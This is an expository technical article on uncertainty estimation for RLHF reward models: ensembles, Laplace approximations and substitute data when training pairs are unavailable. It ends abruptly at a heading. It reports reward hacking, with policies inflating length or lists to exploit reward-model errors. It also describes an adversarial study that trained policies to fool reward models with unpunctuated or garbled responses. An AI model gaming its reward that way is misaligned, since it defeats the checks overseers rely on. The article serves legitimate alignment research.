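# Reward-model uncertainty methods that need the original training data

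## Reward models, their uncertainty, and what a released model leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human judges because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for making a language model helpful and safe, requires scoring far more responses than annotators could read. They collect a limited number of human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the language model. Many reward models are free to download, and people who had no part in training them use them to rank answers, filter data or train their own models.

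A reward model's scores become unreliable on inputs unlike its training data, and a score alone does not show when this has happened. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers retrain the model a few times and compare the copies, approximate a probability distribution over its weights, or measure how far an input lies from the training inputs. In their standard form, all of these methods require the preference data used to train the model. People who download a model often do not have that data, and how much this matters depends on what each method needs from it.

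### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, where a human or machine annotator has marked y⁺ as better. To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that has one output. The network still computes a feature vector for the text, which is a long list of internal activations, and the new layer turns that vector into the score r(x, y).

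Nobody tells the network what score a given response deserves. It learns from differences only, through a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form now standard, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods on reward models, also adopts, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

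Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the n training pairs:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)).

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 when it scores the right response two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the wrong one two points higher.

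Adding a constant c to every score does not change the loss, because the c's cancel in the difference (r(x, y⁺) + c) − (r(x, y⁻) + c). The same holds if c varies from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, not their absolute level. Skywork, the developer of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, gives an example on the series' model card (the descriptive page that accompanies published weights), where the correct answer to a sum about sharing apples scores 23.0 and the incorrect one 3.59. A model that scored both answers 100 points higher would fit the training data equally well. Two copies of a model could therefore agree on every comparison while their scores differed by ten points, and a careless user would mistake that offset for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* guards against this by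 adding a term to the loss of its ensembles that pulls scores toward zero.

### Noisy labels and missing data

In the apple example, σ converts the 19.4-point gap into a probability of less than four in a billion that an annotator would prefer the wrong answer. That probability comes from the fitted curve and doesn't measure how well the training pairs determined the curve at that point, so two kinds of uncertainty need separate names.

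Label noise comes from the annotators. Two careful people can disagree about which of two answers is better, and one person can judge the same pair differently on different days. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, when they re-annotated pairs that people had already verified. Annotators without AI tools reproduced the original label on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones, while language models alone reproduced it on 75% and 63%. Some of this disagreement arose because the original annotators could check facts with search engines and language models, so it overstates the randomness in the labels. More data would not remove the random part, because if people split 60 to 40 on a pair, more votes would only confirm that split.

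Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data and would shrink with more of it. A reward model trained on English chat has little basis for scoring a Finnish legal brief. Many settings of its weights would fit the training pairs about equally well but score the brief very differently.

*RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard decomposition of variance. Let Y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, let θ range over the weight settings that the data leave plausible, and let p_θ be the preference probability under θ. Then

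Var(Y) = Var_θ(p_θ) + E_θ[p_θ(1 − p_θ)].

The first term is epistemic and the second is label noise. Suppose two weight settings are equally plausible. If both give a probability of 0.5, the epistemic term is zero and the noise term is 0.25, because both settings predict that people are divided. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is epistemic. A user who sees only the averaged probability cannot distinguish these cases. For the same reason, a narrow gap between two scores is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, although some researchers use it as an easily computed sign of doubt about a preference.

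The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the reward function r is fixed but unknown, and that all the noise comes from the annotator's choice between the two responses. Any uncertainty about r is then epistemic. Some researchers instead treat the reward as random and train the network to predict both its mean and its spread. *RewardUQ* counts the predicted spread as noise in the data, so the spread does not indicate what the training set failed to cover.

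### How selection turns up errors

This matters mainly because people usually use reward models to find high-scoring text, and that search leads them away from text like the training pairs.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-32 returns a response from the top 1% of the language model's responses, as ranked by the reward model, with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%, compared with 1% for a single draw. Best-of-1000 does so almost every time. Some of those top-ranked responses are excellent, and others are ordinary ones that the reward model has overrated. Best-of-n can't distinguish the two, and between two equally good responses it always keeps the one whose score has the more favorable error.

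Reinforcement learning goes further than best-of-n because it changes the language model (called the policy) instead of only choosing among its outputs. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and the next update builds on it, so after many updates the policy may write text that it would hardly ever have produced at the start. The reward model's training pairs stay fixed throughout. They contain responses from whichever models the annotators compared, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores new text unlike those responses. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. This slows the drift, but the starting policy may itself have been far from the reward model's training data, particularly if the reward model came from somebody else.

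Overoptimization is selecting or training for a high score until true quality falls. This happens when responses with large upward errors in their scores become easier to find than good responses. Ordinary random error does not cause it by itself. If the errors were well behaved and of the same typical size everywhere, the highest-scoring response would be worse than its score suggests but still better than average.

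Reward models do make systematic errors. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favor substance over style, Liu and colleagues report that the earlier Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 picked the better response in 88.9% of the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where the worse response has the better style, its accuracy was 42.1%, which is below chance. A policy trained against that model could earn reward by improving style alone. How soon such errors do damage depends on the reward model and on how strongly the policy is optimized against it. Liu and colleagues also plotted best-of-n results on five tasks with checkable answers. Results kept improving as n grew for every Skywork-Reward-V2 model, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on one set of science questions. This is encouraging, though the best-of-n benchmark has only 32 responses per prompt, and none of them came from a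 policy trained against the reward model under test.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

A common remedy is to replace the score by a cautious version of it,

r(x, y) − k · u(x, y),

where u is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and k sets how much weight it gets. In *RewardUQ* this is the lower end of a confidence interval around the reward. Suppose that response A scores 5 with an uncertainty of 3, and response B scores 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Without a penalty A wins. With k = 1 the adjusted scores are 2 and 3.5, and B wins; the two tie at k = 0.4. Published schemes apply the idea in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, and others drop uncertain responses altogether.

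Only differences in u between responses to the same prompt affect their ranking, so subtracting the same uncertainty from every score changes nothing. Doubling every u while halving k also changes nothing, so a method can get the overall scale wrong and still be useful if it gives larger values to the responses whose scores are less reliable. Choosing k requires a check on quality from outside the reward model.

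Such penalties also miss some errors. If the annotators consistently favoured long answers, more of their labels would make the model more confident that length is good, and u would be small where the score is misleading. The penalty can also lower the score of a response that is unlike the training data because it is better than any response there.

### What a user may have in hand

Any estimate of u needs something beyond the score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) sorted a related family of methods by what they require. These methods detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the original training set. They objected that researchers compare such methods as equals while ignoring what each one requires, although models trained on non-public data have become common. They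 class methods as black-box if they use only inputs and outputs, white-box if they also use the weights and architecture, and open-box if they intervene in training or use training data or a separate validation set.

The black-box methods in the survey use class probabilities, for instance by taking the probability of the most likely class as a measure of confidence. Little of this applies to a reward model, which has one output and no classes. The remaining option is to use the gap between two scores, which has the defect already described.

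A user who has the weights can also apply the method of Jelenić and colleagues, which measures how sharply each layer of the network reacts to small changes in its input. It adds up the squares of all the rates of change between one layer and the next. Networks tend to transform familiar inputs more smoothly than unfamiliar ones, so a high total suggests an OOD input. The calculation uses no training data. On text classifiers built from RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two language models of moderate size, the method did better than the other white-box methods and some open-box ones. These results are for classifiers, and a single-output reward model may behave differently.

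The open-box category is too broad here, and a finer scale of access is needed to separate the methods. One method in the category caps unusually large activations and needs only a single percentile of the training activations. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of a feature vector from a reference mean, scaled by the reference covariance, so it needs means and a covariance. An ensemble needs every labelled pair and the ability to train on them again.

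| What the user has | Category | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Black-box | Gaps between the scores of different responses |
| Weights | White-box | Feature vectors, gradients and layer-by-layer behaviour for any input the user supplies |
| Weights and published summary statistics | Open-box | Comparison of a new input with those statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the training features |
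| Weights and the unlabelled training inputs | Open-box | Any statistic of the features, including ones the publisher never computed |
| Weights, all labelled pairs and the training recipe | Open-box | Retraining the model |

Summary statistics take up little space. The feature vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model have 4,096 entries, so a mean and a full covariance matrix contain about 17 million numbers, or 67 megabytes, regardless of how many pairs were used to compute them. A publisher could release that file without releasing any of the underlying text.

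### What publishers release

Some reward models are released with nearly everything. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* names both of the model's training datasets, which contain about 273,000 and 77,000 pairs according to *RewardUQ*, and Ai2 released 70 reward-model checkpoints from the same project. The smaller dataset is from Skywork, which links to it from the card of its first-generation 8-billion-parameter model. The current version omits 4,957 pairs that overlapped with test prompts from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, so a user with the older file has a slightly different training set from the model's. The release accompanying *HelpSteer2-Preference* also includes the annotators' written reasons for their preferences.

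The InternLM2-Reward series is at the other end. Its weights are open, but Liu and colleagues report that its 2.4 million training pairs are closed.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 series is an intermediate case. The weights of its eight models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are public, along with their licences and code for scoring text. Liu and colleagues also describe much of the training recipe, including a plain Bradley-Terry loss, texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, and batches of 10,240 pairs. Seven of the eight models learned from 26 million pairs, which the team selected from a pool of 40 million called SynPref-40M. In early 2026, neither the model card nor the code repository's page, the two places a user is most likely to look, linked to those pairs. The paper doesn't make clear whether the pairs were released. Its list of contributions describes the models as released and the data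 as collected and curated, but the paper also describes licence, attribution and usage files for the dataset, which one would prepare for distribution, so the pairs may be available elsewhere.

The whole pool came from more than 40 public sources on the Hugging Face platform, but the labelling and filtering that followed make the training data hard to reconstruct. The two named sources, Skywork's first-generation dataset (used as the seed) and Preference 700K, together make up about 2% of the pool. Fewer than a million pairs went through eight rounds of labelling by people and by language models guided by human examples. From the remaining tens of millions, the team kept each pair whose existing label matched the preference of a reward model from those rounds. Where the two differed, language models made the final judgment. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided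 a further check.

To repeat this selection, a user would need the human labels and both intermediate reward models, neither of which is among the eight published models. Someone who gathered the raw sources would get, at best, most of the inputs, mixed with about 14 million pairs that the standard models were not trained on. The eighth model is an experimental variant trained on all 40 million pairs, so its inputs would match, but the discarded pairs would have the wrong labels because the team reversed their preferences before adding them back.

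The paper does describe the data in fair detail. Over 95% of the pairs are in English, about 73% involve information seeking or coding, and over 99% of the samples contain machine-written prompts or responses. A user can choose a plausible substitute dataset from this description, but can't tell how closely it matches the original. A substitute dataset here means any other data used in place of the original training set to compute an uncertainty estimate.

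A method that "needs the training data" may need only one percentile computed from it, or it may need 26 million labelled pairs. A user in this position therefore needs to know what each method computes from the original training set and whether they could obtain that quantity another way.

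## Ensembles of reward models retrained from different seeds

A deep ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random seeds. Researchers treat disagreement among reward models trained this way as epistemic uncertainty, because it shows what the preference pairs leave undecided. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed the method for neural networks generally in 2017. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which uses three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models both to score text and to measure uncertainty, still describes ensembling as the standard approach. Ensembling also relies on the original training set more than any other method does, because every member has to learn from the labelled pairs.

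### Building an ensemble

To build an ensemble of k reward models, a developer

1. copies the weights of the base language model and replaces the last layer with a new one-output layer, whose starting weights come from a random seed;
2. trains the whole network on the preference pairs, in an order that the seed also determines;
3. repeats both steps with new seeds until there are k models;
4. scores each response with all k models and takes the standard deviation of the scores.

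If r_i is the score from model i and r̄ is the mean of the k scores, the uncertainty is

u(x, y) = √[(1/k) Σ (r_i(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²].

A bootstrap ensemble adds variety by training each member on its own random sample of the data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) randomly weighted each pair 0 or 2 for each member, with equal probability, so each member learned from about half of the pairs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead trained every member on all the pairs, because a member trained on fewer pairs is a worse reward model.

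Each member needs a full round of training and an extra network pass for every response it scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put the storage for ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at roughly 90 gigabytes. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several variants that use less computing time and memory, including ensembles of LoRA adapters (small low-rank weight updates) and several scoring layers on one shared network. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that three such layers did about as well as three full models. The members of these variants still learn from labelled pairs.

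### What the labels contribute

Suppose every training pair has a short correct answer and a long wrong one, and the annotators always chose the correct one. A network that rewards correctness fits these labels perfectly, and so does a network that rewards brevity. If the ensemble then compares a long correct answer with a short wrong one, members that learned to reward correctness will prefer the first, and members that learned to reward brevity will prefer the second. The resulting high standard deviation across members indicates that the training data doesn't determine which answer is better.

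If the annotators had instead always chosen the more polite answer in these same pairs, and politeness had nothing to do with length or correctness, both of the earlier rules would fit the labels badly. The members would learn to reward politeness, and they would be unlikely to disagree on a new pair whose answers were equally polite. Changing only the labels would therefore change the ensemble's disagreement.

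A user who has only the inputs can't tell these cases apart. They also can't train an ensemble member, because the loss depends on which response was preferred. Feature distances don't need preference labels because they compare one input with others.

### When a constant looks like disagreement

The last step of the procedure can go wrong even with perfect data, because the training loss doesn't determine the overall level of each member's scores for a given prompt. In the table, two models score three responses to one prompt. Model 2 scores each response 10 points higher than model 1 does, so the models agree on the ranking and on the size of every gap between responses.

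| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the raw scores | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 1, centred | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Model 2, centred | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Standard deviation of the centred scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw standard deviation of 5 is false disagreement. Centring removes it by subtracting each model's mean score over the responses to the prompt (0 for model 1 and 10 for model 2) from that model's scores.

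In this example the false disagreement is the same for all three responses, so a penalty based on it would leave their order unchanged, though a rule that discards uncertain responses might discard all of them. The offset does more harm when the models also disagree about something real. Suppose model 2 scores the responses 11, 12 and 7. It now prefers B to A by one point, while model 1 prefers A to B by one point, and both put C five points below their favourite. The centred standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly reflect the disagreement about A and B and the agreement about C. The raw ones are 4.5, 5.5 and 5, so C looks more uncertain than A. Subtracting half of the raw variance from the mean score would put A five points ahead of B, although their mean scores are equal and the models disagree equally about both. Taking the lower of the two raw scores would be no better,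 because model 1's score is always lower and model 2's would never be used.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made the same point about minimums and medians, and prevented the problem during training. For each pair, they added a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, which pulls scores toward zero, like the extra term in *RewardUQ*. Someone who downloads finished models can't do this and has to centre the scores afterwards. Gleave and Irving avoided offsets by taking the variance of the predicted preference probabilities, which depend only on score differences. But large differences give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the variance can be tiny even when ensemble members disagree about the size of the difference. If one member puts a response 4 points ahead and another puts it 10 points ahead, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.99995.

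Centring also has a drawback, because it makes each response's uncertainty depend on the other responses. If a member overrates one of four responses by 8 points, centring makes that member appear to underrate the other three by 2. This effect is smaller with a larger set of responses.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how large the offsets can be in an ensemble of ten scoring layers on one frozen network. On the Reasoning part of RewardBench, the variance of the members' scores for the preferred response averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged only 0.09. On the Chat part, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. If the errors that remain after removing each member's offset are independent and equally large for the two responses, the offsets account for about 99% of the variance in raw scores on Reasoning and 72% on Chat, and they don't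 affect how the responses are ranked. These shares may differ for models trained separately.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving published the first careful test on language reward models in 2022. They used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and base models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their first experiment was in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which pairs people should label. If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, labels for the most disputed pairs should improve a model more than labels for random ones. Using a 417-million-parameter model, they selected 4,096 pairs, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting by variance did no better than selecting at random. A similar method had helped in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

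This failure could also have occurred because all the pairs were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 when the orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

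The ensembles gave well-calibrated average probabilities but were poor at separating epistemic uncertainty from label noise. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. They also noted that summarization is a narrow task and that other tasks might give better results.

Later work with larger models found a sharper pattern. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models from different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the measure of true quality. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to fool the first model while scoring badly with the second. Because that policy was trained to produce disagreement,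 the second figure is weak evidence about milder cases. The first figure is also weaker evidence against using disagreement than it looks, because a poor response can be scored accurately. Still, the results suggest that very large disagreement is a useful warning and that small differences in disagreement are mostly noise.

### Ensembles against overoptimization

A weak measure of error might still protect a policy if it works on the text that optimization produces. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized against the small models and used the gold model to check whether quality had improved. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

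They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- the mean, r̄;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores;
- the uncertainty-weighted score, r̄ − λ · variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three methods ended about 30% above the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% above it when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the mean eventually led to overoptimization, while the other two methods did not.

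Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reduced it, but stopping it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximized the mean reward, but only about 20% when the policy was also penalized for variance. Without the penalty, the policy moved toward text on which the members disagreed. This is good evidence that disagreement carries information about the errors a policy exploits, at least when the true reward comes from another reward model and much of the noise is random.

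Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later showed that the three methods are versions of a single formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the plausible rewards and β is the weight of the drift penalty. When β is very large the formula gives the mean, and when β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. In between, a second-order approximation gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ should equal 1/(2β). For the drift penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, this makes λ equal to 50, far above the 0.1 they used when they tracked the variance. At such a small β the approximation holds only if the members nearly agree, and otherwise the formula is close to the worst case.

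The variance penalty did less well in a later test. In the current version of their paper, Banerjee and colleagues used twenty scoring layers on a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter network and measured how often a trained policy ended up worse than its starting point. For a 7-billion-parameter policy with the loosest limit on drift, this happened 64% of the time without a penalty and 62% with λ = 0.1. The figure fell to 5% when they instead centred each score and divided it by its variance, so the variance estimates were evidently useful even though the penalty barely helped. Part of the problem may be that the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

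### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

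The models' choices differed much more. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% if they did not. An ensemble whose members share a pretrained network therefore misses some of the uncertainty.

The more varied ensembles also gave better results. In best-of-64 sampling on the same task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice. Using the mean reward, the rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90.0% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the last figure to 89.5%, so the gain came from averaging, not from the uncertainty estimate. At the smallest size, the subtraction helped a little.

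None of the ensembles stopped reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in ways people would not endorse. In the chat task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble with varied pretraining. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members mostly showed the same tendencies, so disagreement among them did not reveal the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but that members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

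Disagreement within an ensemble does not measure the error its members share. Suppose each of k members has error variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The expected variance among the members is then (1 − ρ)v, while the error of their mean has variance ρv + (1 − ρ)v/k. If ρ is 0.9, the variance among members is a tenth of v, and averaging a thousand members still leaves an error variance of about nine tenths of v. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this kind of covariance to analyse ensembles and, like Gleave and Irving, reports a negative result for selecting by disagreement.

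Users can rarely vary the pretraining of a model they download. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 networks, but a user can't repeat the pretraining of Llama 3.1 with a new seed.

### Training new members on a substitute dataset

In all of these studies, the researchers had the labelled pairs. A user without them might train an ensemble on another preference dataset and attach its standard deviation to the released model's scores. But that standard deviation estimates how much reward models trained on the substitute dataset disagree, and the released model was trained on different data.

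The uncertainty estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the released model was trained on English chat and code, and the substitute dataset contains English chat and Finnish legal text. The new members will agree about a Finnish legal brief because they were trained on many of them, so the user will trust a score that the original data did little to determine. The new members will disagree about code, so the user will distrust scores that the original data determined well.

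Models trained on 50,000 pairs will also usually disagree more than models trained on the 26 million pairs used for most of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. If the smaller dataset multiplied every standard deviation by the same factor, a smaller penalty weight would correct for it, but this would not fix errors that vary by topic.

The substitute ensemble works best on text unlike anything in either dataset, such as the garbled output of a policy that has drifted far. The new members may then disagree for the same reason that the released model is unreliable. A simpler option is to use the ensemble's mean as the reward and drop the released model. The standard deviation then describes the model in use, but the user loses whatever accuracy the larger original dataset provided.

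A variation is to have the released model label the substitute pairs. This removes the difference between annotators, but errors are then measured against the released model instead of human preferences. In Gleave and Irving's second experiment, a trained reward model also supplied the labels. Disagreement within the ensemble weakly measured how far the ensemble was from that model, but gave no information about how far that model was from human preferences. If the released model overrates long answers, the new members will learn to overrate them too, and their disagreement won't reveal the error.

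### Fine-tuning copies of the released model

A user could also make several copies of the released model and train each one briefly on the substitute dataset with a different seed. Each copy keeps much of what the released model learned and stays close to the model whose uncertainty the user wants to estimate.

When copies of a reward model are trained further on a substitute dataset, the amount of training largely determines how much they disagree. Before this training, the copies are identical and the standard deviation of their scores is zero. More steps or a higher learning rate moves them apart, and with enough training they become models of the substitute dataset. Their disagreement does not correspond at any point to the uncertainty that the original data left. Giving each copy a new random scoring layer makes the copies differ from the start, but they must then relearn from the substitute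 labels how to turn features into scores.

The copies also inherit the released model's mistakes. Ensemble members that share only a pretrained network already make many of the same errors, and these copies share the preference training as well. Where the substitute labels contradict the released model, all the copies may shift together, which changes their mean but leaves their disagreement small. That shift could be informative, but it reflects both the released model's errors and differences between the two groups of annotators.

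### Pooling unrelated public reward models

The third option needs no training. A user downloads several public reward models, scores each response with all of them, and measures how much they disagree. The models often have different base networks. This kind of variety helped in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, and a user could not otherwise afford it.

The reward models' scores first need to be put on a common scale. Centring them is not enough, because the models also differ in how far apart they place good and bad responses, partly due to label noise. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, a model that fits them well puts the two responses ln 3, or about 1.1 points, apart. If they always choose it, the loss does not limit the gap, which can grow to 10 points or more. A reasonable procedure is to centre each model's scores within each prompt and then divide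 them by that model's standard deviation over all prompts. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt would exaggerate trivial differences between nearly equal responses.

After this adjustment, the disagreement still has several sources. One model's annotators may have preferred brief answers and another's detailed ones. More data from each group would only reinforce that disagreement, so it is not epistemic uncertainty. Agreement can also mislead, because public models often share training data. Ai2's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was trained partly on Skywork's first-generation dataset, so its scores are not fully independent confirmation of a Skywork model's.

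Bukharin and colleagues provide the best evidence that pooling can work. They looked for weaknesses in two target models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by training a policy to write responses that the target scored highly and a second model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored poorly. They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the target preferred the policy's response to another that outside judges considered better. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

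Comparing a released model with unrelated models can therefore reveal serious errors without any of the released model's training data. However, the experiment searched for extreme disagreement and relied on people and other language models to confirm which model was wrong. It doesn't show that the disagreement between two public models on an ordinary response is a good estimate of either model's uncertainty.

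## A Laplace approximation over a reward model's adapter weights

Unlike an ensemble, whose members each have to learn from labelled pairs, a Laplace approximation starts from one trained model. It treats the trained weights as the centre of a Gaussian distribution over possible weights and sets the spread by how steeply the training loss rises around that centre. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the underlying method in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used it on a language reward model in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

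The method runs after training and doesn't require retraining the model. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, which surveys the method and introduces a software library for it, say that it works even on a network "downloaded off-the-shelf". Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, class it among the methods that need the training data, and it does need that data, because someone has to run the model over the training pairs to measure how steeply the loss rises. This pass uses only part of the information in the pairs.

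### From trained weights to a variance for each response

Yang and colleagues trained their reward model with a LoRA adapter, which leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer maps its input a to W₀a + BAa. They used rank 8, so for a 512-by-512 W₀ with 262,144 entries, B and A have 8,192 entries in total. In the derivation, θ stands for the adapter's entries only, and all other weights stay fixed.

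The first step is to read the trained weights as the most probable ones. Before seeing any data, assume that each weight follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Write m_i for the margin on training pair i, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability of θ given the data is, apart from a constant,

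E(θ) = −Σ log σ(m_i(θ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first term is the usual training loss, summed over the pairs instead of averaged. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training that minimizes E ends at θ*, the peak of the distribution, or posterior mode.

The second step approximates E near θ* by a quadratic:

E(θ) ≈ E(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

Here g is the gradient of E at θ* and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) gives this as the reason the expansion is simple.

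Third, the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−E(θ)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

To get from weights to scores, Yang and colleagues replaced the network by a linear approximation,

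r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ*(x, y) + J(x, y)ᵀ(θ − θ*),

where J(x, y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so each response's score has the trained model's score as its mean and a variance of

Λ(x, y) = J(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ J(x, y).

Suppose the model has only the two weights just mentioned and no interaction between them. A response with gradient (3, 0) depends only on the well-determined weight, so its score has a variance of 9/100, or a standard deviation of 0.3. A response with gradient (0, 3) depends only on the other weight, and its score has a standard deviation of 1.5. The variance is large when a score depends on weights that the training pairs constrain only weakly.

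Instead of using the linear approximation, one can draw random weights from the Gaussian and run the full network with each draw. Daxberger and colleagues report that this can perform poorly with the usual approximations to H. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) points out that the Gaussian can also put probability on weights that fit the training data badly.

In practice, implementations depart from this derivation in two ways. First, Yang and colleagues trained with zero weight decay, so λ did not affect θ* and was introduced only afterwards. The Riemannian paper calls tuning λ after training theoretically unjustified but says it has proved crucial to good results. Second, a full Hessian for a million adapter weights would have a trillion entries, so implementations keep only the diagonal or use a Kronecker factorization, which replaces each layer's block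 of H with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices.

The variance Λ has the same defect as raw ensemble disagreement, because the data add no curvature for weight changes that shift all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. The clearest case is a constant b that the scoring layer adds to every score. Only the prior constrains b, so it adds 1/λ to every variance, or 100 if λ is 0.01. This doesn't affect the ranking under a variance penalty, but it can under a standard-deviation penalty. In the example, it raises the two responses' standard deviations from 0.3 and 1.5 to 10.00 and 10.11, which removes most of the difference between them. An adapter has no such constant, but it may be able to produce nearly the same shift. Subtracting the average gradient over a prompt's responses from each response's gradient before computing Λ removes the problem, as centring does for an ensemble.

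### The 2024 experiment

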